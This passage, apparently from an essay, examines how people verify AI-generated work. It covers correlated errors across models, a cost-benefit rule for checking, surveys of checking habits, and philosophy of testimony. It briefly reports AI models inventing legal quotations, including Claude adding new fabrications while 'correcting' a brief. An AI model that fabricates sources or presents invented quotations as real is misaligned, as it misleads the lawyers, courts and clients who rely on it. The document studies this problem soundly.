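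A domain expert is the person most likely to notice an omission, but much depends on what the sender asks. An expert who is asked "Does this look right?" may well check only for plausibility and pass both an invented report with a sensible title and a growth rate that is a point too high. The expert is more likely to mention the subsidy if the sender asks, "What would change the decision to build that isn't in here?"

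### Why a second model adds less than it seems to

Checking AI output with a second model is quicker and cheaper than asking any expert. One California lawyer relied on this method for two appeal briefs, according to the court's opinion, published by FindLaw. He wrote the drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors, and filed them without reading them. Nearly all the quotations in the opening brief were made up. The court held that his reliance on AI was no excuse and sanctioned him.

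A second model can do the lawyer's source check for him if it opens each case and compares the quotations, although it can make mistakes. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites. If the second model reads only the brief, it can assess whether the quotations seem right but can't check them against the cases.

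Another opinion helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and the share of false claims that both accept is 0.5%. If the worse model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, that share rises to 5%.

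Real models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. In the example, that correlation would raise false agreement from 0.5% to about 2.1%. The weaker model would expose about 57% of the better model's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. Choosing a model from a different family helps only a little. In measurements of the models' internal activity, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of measuring showed no reduction.

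When two models make different errors, their disagreement can alert the analyst, but models often make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with an expected one-third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

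Using more models as judges doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority view of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

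Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to any of the 17. The correlations between pairs of models would predict fewer than half as many such problems.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed experiments in which students asked a model each question 50 times. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

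These researchers mostly tested models without search on hard questions, so their figures are not error rates for office memos. Agreement was also some evidence of accuracy, since Ding found a positive link between consistency and accuracy for every model he tested. But disagreement is more useful to the analyst. If two models give different growth rates for the same market and years, at least one is wrong, and she has learned with little effort which figure to check.

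### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can afford to use every method on every sentence. A simple rule for choosing is that a check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and its cost:

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c > 0

In this rule, p is the chance that the work contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check catches it, and L is the loss if the error is passed on. The chance that the checker wrongly changes correct work is f, and the resulting loss is M. The cost of checking is c.

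Suppose the memo's growth figure has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong. A check would catch the error 80% of the time, and catching it would save the client $5,000. The checker also has a 1% chance of spoiling a correct figure, at a loss of $2,000, and the check takes $40 worth of someone's time. These numbers are invented. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two rows each change one assumption.

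| Case | Expected loss avoided | Expected harm from wrong changes | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of error | $80 | $20 | $40 | +$20 |
| 0.5% chance of error | $20 | $20 | $40 | −$40 |
| 2% chance of error, but the sender bears a tenth of both losses | $8 | $2 | $40 | −$34 |

With these stakes, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above about 1.5%. So passing on AI output unchecked can be reasonable if the model is reliable enough for the task and a mistake would do little damage.

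In the last case, the check is still worth $20 to the sender, manager and client combined. But the sender pays the full cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so a sender who thinks only of herself will skip it. The preprint *AI Debt* argues that the burden of unvalidated AI work often falls on someone other than the person who created it.

The loss L depends on what the recipient will do with the figure. If the client would build the warehouses whether growth was 8.8% or 10%, L is close to zero. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how well AI models judge whether a check is worthwhile, using 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In 17, no available test could have reduced later losses. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven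 models bought it.

The rule also applies to each further check, which can catch only what earlier checks have missed. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar condition for chains of AI agents: a more thorough check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the extra loss it prevents. In the first case above, a check that catches 80% of errors reduces the chance of error from 2% to 0.4%. A second, identical check would have a net value of about −$44. That estimate is generous, since errors that get past one checker are probably harder for the next one to find.

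Overestimating how many errors a check catches can therefore lead someone to stop checking too early. Suppose an error could lose $10,000 and the analyst has already asked a second model. If she believes it caught 90% of errors, she will put the remaining chance of error at 0.2%, and a $40 human check won't seem worth making. If it actually caught 57%, the remaining chance is about 0.9%, and the human check is worth about $9 more than it costs.

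### Not knowing when to stop

The rule gives a clear answer only if someone supplies the numbers, and p is especially hard to know. A firm could estimate it by thoroughly checking a sample of past figures. But if the true error rate were 1.5%, the break-even point in the example, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 200 figures. The consulting firm that gives clients 200 AI-generated figures a year would have to check a full year's figures perfectly, and find no errors, to be reasonably sure that it could stop checking. By then it might be using a different model, whose error rate could be different.

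Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes the "verification burden" on workers in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), linking the term to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. For Feigh, the burden is the mental effort of regaining authority over work that one has partly handed to a machine while remaining responsible for the result. People checking work don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, so they have no obvious point at which to stop, whereas people who write something themselves generally know when it is done.

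Her account also suggests that d falls as p falls. Airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones, and Feigh expects something similar of people who check AI output. If so, a better model makes fewer errors, but the checker is more likely to miss each one. In the example, an 80% chance of catching an error might be realistic when one figure in ten is wrong, but too optimistic when one in two hundred is wrong.

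The cost c can also grow, because correcting an error creates new text that needs checking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reports that a Louisiana lawyer had the AI model Claude generate a brief and gave it to a human law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without review, and it contained more inventions. The clerk's check had caught errors in the first version but did not cover the second. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000.

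For some work, checking may use up the time that AI saves. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that this is often true for lawyers, whose duties to the court require them to verify whatever they file. In a commentary for the Taipei Times (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to speed up work where errors do little harm and output is easy to test. In one large field study, an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' productivity by about 14%, while in a randomized trial, experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools. The programmers were using tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, so the 19% is now mainly of historical interest.

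Frey's distinction is more convincing than a general paradox. A lawyer who uses AI to find cases can check every quotation and still save time, because finding a suitable case can take hours and confirming that a quotation appears in it can take minutes. Yuvaraj's argument is stronger for work that consists of close reading, such as summarizing a long contract. Someone who has to read the whole contract to verify the summary saves little more than the time it would take to type one.

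### When the checker makes the work worse

Human review can make results worse, but people tend to assume it can only help, so the term f is easy to overlook. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI is now more accurate than people in many more tasks. Even on the simple questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models outscored the human volunteers.

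Leaving money aside, a check raises accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, so p·d must exceed (1 − p)·f. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives rough estimates of d and f for people who use only their own judgment. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers (d) and 7% of its right ones (f). Even if reviewers like these replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one, they would improve on the chatbot's answers only if it was wrong more than about 27% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody had asked the participants to check anything.

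Adding AI reviewers can also lower accuracy. On one of Kohli's sets of sentences, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, but the majority vote of all nine models was right only 77.7% of the time because the weaker models outvoted the best one on questions it got right.

This is a good argument against letting a less accurate reviewer overrule the model on instinct, but a much weaker one against verification, because the checker doesn't need to know more than the model. The manager might estimate cold-storage growth far less accurately than the model, but he can still open the association's report, see 8.8% and correct the slide.

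Verification can also introduce errors. If the manager opens last year's edition of the report by mistake, he may replace a correct figure with an outdated one, and he will feel sure of it because he has checked. The more accurate the model, the fewer such mistakes it takes for checking to do more harm than good. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and the manager catches 80% of its errors, his checking improves accuracy only if he spoils fewer than about one in 120 of the correct figures.

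## What studies of knowledge work show about checking

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports an October survey of people who work on software for quantum computers. Of the 621 who answered a question about AI-generated code, only 5% said they don't verify it at all. In a much larger survey of employees around the world, two-thirds of those who use AI at work admitted that they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Both figures could be right, since the first describes people's usual practice and the second includes anyone who has skipped checking even once. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as checking. The analyst who skimmed the cold-storage memo could have truthfully told either group of researchers that she reviews what AI gives her.

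Surveys record what people say they do, and interviews add how and why they do it. Logs record part of what they actually do. To find out whether a check catches errors, researchers need a controlled task with known errors.

### What people report

The two-thirds figure comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Fieldwork ran in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Among employees who use AI, about 34% said they had never relied on its output without evaluating the information, 24% said they rarely had, and 42% said they had done so sometimes or more often. The widely quoted 66% combines the last two groups, so it includes people who almost always check. In response to separate questions, about half said they regularly engage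 critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it.

The word "rarely" has been lost as the figure has been repeated. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, write that 66% of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy", which sounds as if two-thirds of employees do this habitually. The memo's growth figure similarly lost its footnote when it was moved to the slide.

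Ryser and colleagues' own survey has a more informative breakdown. They asked 187 users of AI models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they deal with false output. About 38% said they always verify what they receive, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. These are not rates for office work, because a quarter of the whole sample were students and the questions concerned everyday use. The 38% figure is also somewhat too high, since some of those people also said they rely on AI summaries without checking them. They may not have thought of a summary as something that could be wrong, although a model can misdescribe a document it has just read.

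Results for the general public in the United States are broadly similar. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer in May 2025, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Only 13% said "always", far fewer than in Ryser and colleagues' survey. This doesn't show that Americans are less careful, because the question was open-ended and another 28% wrote little more than "yes", some of whom may also check every time. About a quarter of the answers mentioned actual verification, meaning comparing the output with another source.

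Commercial polls deserve less weight than any of these. Suppose a company that sells résumé-writing tools announces that a third of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output. The number would be plausible, but "review" could mean anything from glancing at the output to spending an afternoon checking it against sources, and "occasionally" may be often enough for someone who uses AI to tidy up emails. Companies also run these polls partly for publicity, and they often publish the percentages with little about how they found respondents or which answers they excluded.

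Online surveys about whether people check AI output need careful screening because chatbots may have written some of the answers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) received 583 submissions for the survey of software developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and kept 203. They removed 251 because people had finished too quickly, and others because they were duplicates or came from bots. One rejected submission included a written answer that began, "A strong survey response would be:".

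KPMG also has commercial interests, and its Australian firm helps fund the Melbourne research. But the report gives the wording of the questions and the range of answers, so readers can see that the 66% includes "rarely".

In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025), who led the Melbourne survey, report that 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. These figures, too, include people who did so only rarely, but they mean that a manager can't count on being told which memos need a closer look. The survey also found that 56% said AI use had led them to make mistakes in their work. That figure includes only mistakes people knew about, and the researchers suspect that respondents underreported bad habits even in an anonymous survey.

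### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three real examples of using it and analyzed 936 in all. Participants said they had thought critically about the task in 555 of these examples, or 59%. Critical thinking was broader than verification here, since it also covered things like setting a clear goal and rewriting a request that had produced a poor answer.

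Participants also rated, on five-point scales, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves without AI, and that they could evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of self-confidence and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. For someone with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI implies a chance of about 42%, and one more point of self-confidence implies about 65%.

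Lee and colleagues found that how good a person thought the AI was at the task mattered. Once they took these ratings into account, neither people's general trust in AI nor the type of task, such as creating something or looking up information, made a detectable difference.

The associations come from one questionnaire, so the study can't show that trusting AI makes people stop thinking. The influence could run the other way, since someone who barely looked at an answer may decide afterwards that the AI was up to the job. The lower rate of critical thinking may also have been sensible, if people were right to be confident in the AI. Lee and colleagues did not examine the output, so they couldn't separate justified confidence in AI's spelling from misplaced confidence in its market research. They had also shown participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying a piece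 of code, which may have led more of them to remember thinking critically.

When participants described what they had done, 125 mentioned testing the output against clear requirements, such as whether code ran or a text followed the client's brief, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside information or their own knowledge. Only 23 mentioned looking up the sources the AI had cited. These counts are probably too low because people were describing what came to mind, but opening the cited sources would have exposed most errors of the kind courts now punish.

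Participants also explained what had kept them from thinking critically or made it difficult. The table gives the number who mentioned each obstacle.

| Obstacle | Participants (of 319) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 | Making a passage sound more professional, which the user "knew" ChatGPT could do |
| Difficulty improving the output | 72 | A document that colleagues criticized and the user didn't know how to fix |
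| Difficulty inspecting the output | 58 | Mathematics or translation that the user couldn't judge |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 | Social media posts, summaries of meetings |
| Lack of time | 44 | A sales representative with a daily quota |
| AI played only a secondary part | 14 | An image used as a visual reference |
| Checking was not part of the job | 11 | Marketing text that another part of the team would verify |

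The last obstacle is rare in these data but important for work that people pass on. The person who wrote the marketing text reasonably relied on colleagues whose job was to verify and rewrite it. The analyst could have told herself that her manager would do the same, but he didn't know there was anything to verify.

### Making output safe to send

In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Producing a draft was seldom the hard part for these workers, whose name or business was at stake. Their effort went into what Abdulhamid and colleagues call release work, making a document defensible before it reaches a client or another outsider.

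Staff at a Kenyan law firm may use AI as a starting point but must then consult the statutes and government reports. A librarian checks with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament has changed the law. A consultant in financial services gives three AI tools the same request and compares the answers. The head of research at a printing company lets AI analyze figures but makes every financial decision personally. The librarian's check is stronger than the consultant's because it relies on official sources, whereas the three AI tools may all make the same mistake.

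One sales and marketing lead clicked on the links ChatGPT had given as sources and found that they led nowhere. The answer seemed correct, so the lead looked for other references that would "defend what it has outputted". Searching for support sometimes verifies a claim, but someone who looks for support can usually find some, especially for a claim as ordinary as a market growing by 10% a year. An analyst checking that figure would do better to search for the market's growth rate than for a page that says 10%.

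The work professionals do on AI output before passing it on can also make its origin harder to see. One business adviser rewrote AI drafts in their own words to make it difficult or impossible for people to tell where the drafts came from. Others edited for tone, or to make an email sound like them. A client who notices the personal style may assume that the sender has also thought about the facts.

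The interviews date from July to October 2023, when several participants were using a version of ChatGPT whose information stopped in September 2021. The dead links and outdated laws may be less common now, but the participants' reason for checking still applies: a client might ask where a claim came from. Abdulhamid and colleagues relied mainly on people's own accounts, and note that these could not show whether the finished work was any good. One participant had used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field they knew little about and believed the result went far beyond what experienced people had offered, but nobody in the interview could judge whether it did.

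For Anthropic's more recent *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for a course on using AI. Of these, 51% described comparing the output with something external, such as source documents, their own data, a test, another person or a second AI. Anthropic's researchers had expected most to describe reading through it for obvious errors. The participants were volunteers and most used AI every day, so 51% is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

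### What logs record

Conversation logs show what users did in a conversation, without the faulty memory or self-flattery that can affect interviews. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, recording whether users showed any of 11 behaviors, including checking facts, pointing out missing context and questioning the model's reasoning.

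In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning.

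One explanation is that people stop asking questions when the work looks finished. That would fit the analyst, who changed a heading and cut a paragraph but never asked where the 10% came from. Anthropic also suggests that artifacts may more often be things like page designs, for which factual accuracy matters less, and that users may check them outside the log, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The differences are also small. They give some reason to suspect that polish discourages checking, but testing this would require a controlled comparison in which people get the same content in rough and polished form.

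Anthropic found that users who built on Claude's first answer were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not, and it advises people to continue the conversation past that answer. But longer conversations give users more chances to question the reasoning, so some of this difference would appear even if continuing did not make users more careful. The sample also left out very brief exchanges, so it might not include an analyst who asks for a memo, copies it and closes the window.

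### Developers and AI code

Software developers are the best-studied group, partly because their work leaves records and partly because they routinely review each other's code. They have also handed more of their work to AI than most professions have. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

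Developers generally say they check AI-written code. In the quantum-software survey, 79% reported reviewing it by hand and 60% reported automated tests or verification. Only 59% agreed that the code was accurate, although 83% agreed that AI made their work more efficient and effective. Among the 203 developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 56% said they inspect the changes an AI agent makes and 38% said they rely on automated tests. But 51% found it hard to spot flaws in plausible-looking code, and 69% said line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

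Wu and colleagues also found that developers who review code carefully may not check a coding agent's actions as carefully. An agent often stops to ask whether it may run a command or open a file. The command could delete data, or the file could contain passwords, and the finished code might show no sign of either. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all AI-generated code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more requests.

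The same could happen with a memo that an AI agent has researched. The analyst might read every sentence without checking which websites the agent searched or noticing that it gave up on the government's statistics page.

Bodkin and colleagues measured how many comments human reviewers left per line of new code in leading open-source AI projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate fell to 36% of its early-2024 level on changes that showed signs of AI assistance and to 46% on other changes, so most of the decline occurred whether or not a developer had visibly used AI. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very productive accounts were responsible for it.

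Comments per line are an imperfect measure of care. A reviewer who reads good code and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. If a project's output doubles while its reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate halves even though nobody has become lazier. Less discussion per line still matters to the people who use the software, whatever the cause. Some developers say openly that they have stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

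According to Wu and colleagues, logs from millions of sessions with Anthropic's coding agent show that experienced users more often let it act without asking for approval, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The logs can't show whether these users interrupt at the right moments.

### Stakes, expertise and time

People in nearly all of these studies say they check more when more depends on the answer. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 of the 319 participants said they had thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, compared with 74 who wanted to improve the work and 13 who wanted to learn something. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said how much they verify depends on the possible consequences. A respondent in the US public survey checked because "I do not want to send something wrong out to a client".

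A sensible rule for checking would recommend this, but it works only if the sender knows the stakes. The stakes rose after the analyst had decided how much to check, and nobody went back to ask her.

Expertise has two opposing effects on checking. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study was more likely to verify answers they couldn't judge from memory, and an expert may not need to look things up. Yet Lee and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. Someone may also want to check but lack the ability, like a beginner who knows that a translation needs checking but has no way to do it.

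Anthropic's 2026 interviews support this explanation. Lack of expertise was the obstacle participants named most often. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves at 3.9 for knowing when to verify, 3.7 for judging whether output is correct and 3.5 for judging whether it is complete. Judging completeness would have revealed the missing warehouse subsidy, but there is no source to open for information the output leaves out.

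The evidence on time is less consistent. Forty-four of Lee and colleagues' participants blamed a lack of time. In the Melbourne survey, employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI, but the correlation was 0.31, so strain accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Anthropic expected time pressure to be the main obstacle in its interviews, but it was not. However, people who volunteer for an unpaid interview about their working habits are probably less rushed than a sales representative who could lose their job for missing a quota. A lack of time and a lack of expertise may also be hard to tell apart, since learning enough to judge an answer takes time.

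### Saying one checks and catching errors

None of the survey, interview or log studies compared what people approved with the correct answer. Someone who says "I always check" may check thoroughly and still miss half of the errors.

The controlled experiments suggest that this happens often. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers and the physicians in Pakistan were free to check the AI's answers, but did worse when it was wrong. In an earlier experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. In a survey about the quality of their work, the programmers with the assistant would have given more reassuring answers.

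Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that checking requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. The result may not apply to experienced developers working with familiar code, but professionals often turn to AI for subjects they don't know, as the analyst did.

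People do learn from errors they discover. In Anthropic's interviews, participants gave 18 substantial accounts of missing a mistake by Claude, and half of the people who gave them said they had changed how they work. Some began asking Claude to quote its source before giving a recommendation, and others began approving each step of a long task. However, they could learn only from mistakes that someone eventually noticed. If nobody compares the 10% figure with the association's report, the analyst will think the memo turned out fine.

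The share of errors people catch depends on how well they check as well as how often. For a rough calculation, suppose people check 59% of AI output, the share of examples in which Lee and colleagues' participants reported thinking critically, and that errors are equally common in the rest. If a check catches 80% of the errors in the output it covers, people will stop about 47% of all errors before passing the work on. If it catches only 20%, about the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected, they will stop about 12%. An employer who asked staff only how often they check would get the same answer, 59%, in both cases.

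## Why relying on AI output differs from relying on an expert's word

The manager in the cold-storage example put his analyst's growth figure on a slide without opening any sources. Few people would call that careless, because managers routinely take their analysts' word, as patients take their doctors', and most offices couldn't function otherwise. So someone who skips the check on AI output can fairly ask why a model should get less trust than a colleague, especially if the model is right more often.

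Philosophers have long studied how people learn things from what others tell them, which they call testimony whether or not it happens in court. A human expert usually knows the subject, sounds as if she knows it, and has to answer for her mistakes, but a language model can sound knowledgeable without knowing the subject or having to answer for its mistakes.

### Belief without evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could track down the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that they are still rational, because a person can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for a belief. A patient with an irregular heartbeat may know almost nothing about hearts,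 but he has evidence about his cardiologist, who trained for years and has examined him.

Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", a claim many readers resist. A patient who diagnoses himself after an afternoon of reading has replaced his doctor's judgment with a worse one. He can raise objections, but the doctor is better able to judge them.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained where a given number in the paper came from.

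But Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on each other is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The client relied on the firm, the manager on the analyst, and the analyst on the model. If the model took its 10% from the trade association's report, the chain ends with the people who surveyed the warehouses. If the model made the number up, nobody has evidence for it, though the client's slide looks the same in either case.

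### What a layperson can go on

Hardwig admits that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He considers a layperson, such as a juror, who must decide which of two disagreeing supposed experts to believe, and lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past record. The analyst has one memo and no competing expert to compare it with, but each kind of evidence also bears on how far she should trust the model.

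A layperson who can follow an argument and confirm its premises no longer has to trust its source, whether that is a person or a model. Usually she can't assess the premises and has to judge how the speaker argues instead. Goldman thinks it is some evidence of expertise if one speaker answers every objection and the other can't. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give. Such replies are almost no evidence of expertise in a model, which is quick and fluent even when it is wrong. Developers also train models partly on people's preferences between answers, which may reward a convincing manner as well as accuracy.

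Agreement from a second expert helps only if that expert might have disagreed. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim. Once the layperson has taken X's opinion into account, Y's agreement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

To use invented numbers, suppose the analyst thinks the model's figure is 90% likely to be right, and a second source would confirm a right figure 95% of the time. If the source would also confirm a wrong figure 95% of the time, she learns nothing from its agreement, as in Goldman's case of a guru's blind follower. If it would confirm a wrong figure 60% of the time, its agreement raises her confidence to about 93%, and if only 10% of the time, to about 99%. Models share many of their errors, so a second model's agreement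 is weaker evidence than agreement from a source that got its figure independently.

Credentials count as evidence because established experts award them to people who have shown they know a field's methods and basic facts. A model's closest equivalent is a test score. An exam for people samples a few topics, and the examiner infers the rest, since someone who can value a company can almost certainly read a table. The uneven results in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that this inference is riskier for a model.

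A model may be less biased than a person. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model earns no fee for a favorable conclusion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists this freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI advice. But Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because asking a second expert won't reveal it. Tests that reward guessing could give many models such a bias.

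Goldman suspects that the best evidence of expertise is a past record. A layperson today can't judge whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true evidently has a method, even if the layperson never learns what it is. This evidence can be easier to get for a model than for a person, because a firm can test a model on 300 questions with known answers in an afternoon, and few consultants would agree to such a test.

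The results would apply only to that version of the model, with those tools, on that kind of question. Many claims in office work, such as a figure for how fast the cold-storage market grew in 2025, also can't be confirmed by simple observation the way a predicted eclipse can.

### Is someone's word a reason by itself?

Goldman's list is for a listener who wants evidence about the speaker, but some philosophers think listeners can often do without such evidence. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whose views Goldman discusses, hold that people may accept what others say unless they have a reason not to. C. A. J. Coady defends a similar default, partly because nobody observes enough firsthand to establish that people's statements are generally reliable.

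Elizabeth Fricker, by contrast, argues that a listener must keep assessing the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Goldman himself thinks that children may gather more evidence than Coady allows, since adults mostly talk to small children about things they can both see. Jennifer Lackey takes a position between the two sides, holding that the listener needs some positive reason for belief and that the speaker's statement must also be reliable.

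Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman argue that telling someone something does more than give them evidence. A footprint is evidence that someone walked by, but nobody has assured you that they did. A person who tells you something offers you her assurance, in Moran's terms, or invites your trust, in Hinchman's. If what she told you is false, you have a complaint against her as well as a mistaken belief.

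This dispute matters less for AI output than one might expect. Even if the default view is right and covers machines, an example from Goldman shows how easily the default lapses. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby describes the make and color of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. An analyst is in the same position when she learns that a model wrote "according to the association's annual report" without opening any report. On Fricker's view, she needed evidence from the start. On Moran's and Hinchman's views, a sentence without anyone's assurance is at best like the footprint, and its worth depends on how reliably such sentences turn out true.

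In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that people use a capacity called "epistemic vigilance" to judge whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether a claim fits what they already know. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) notes that fluent, authoritative answers from a model can lower this vigilance. It also describes people who turn to AI because they find human advisers biased or unreliable. That may be a good reason to leave an adviser, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are accurate.

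### An argument in three steps

The case for treating AI output differently from an expert's word goes like this:

1. People may take an expert's word unchecked because the expert vouches for it, shows signs that track competence, and has to answer questions and account for mistakes.
2. A model does not vouch for its output or answer for errors, and its signs of competence are the same when it is wrong.
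3. Relying on a model's output therefore needs another basis, either a known record on that kind of task or a check.

Vouching for a claim means inviting others to rely on it and to hold you responsible if it is wrong. People need this from each other because, as the forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* points out, most of what they hear is hard to verify for themselves. Vouching is also a kind of evidence, because the person who vouches has a reason to be careful. An analyst who tells her manager that she took a figure from the association's report will be in trouble if he opens the report and the figure isn't there.

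The second step depends on what it takes to assert something. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an action the speaker is responsible for. If machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't be responsible for the quality of their claims either. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that a model inherits the artifacts of testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training will preserve the typical wording of a practice better than details such as who made a claim or what counts against it. That would explain how a memo can read like a market report but cite a report that doesn't exist.

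The claim about signs of competence is too strong. Lange writes that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt, but the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were somewhat informative. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a model's tone reveals less than readers expect a human expert's tone to reveal.

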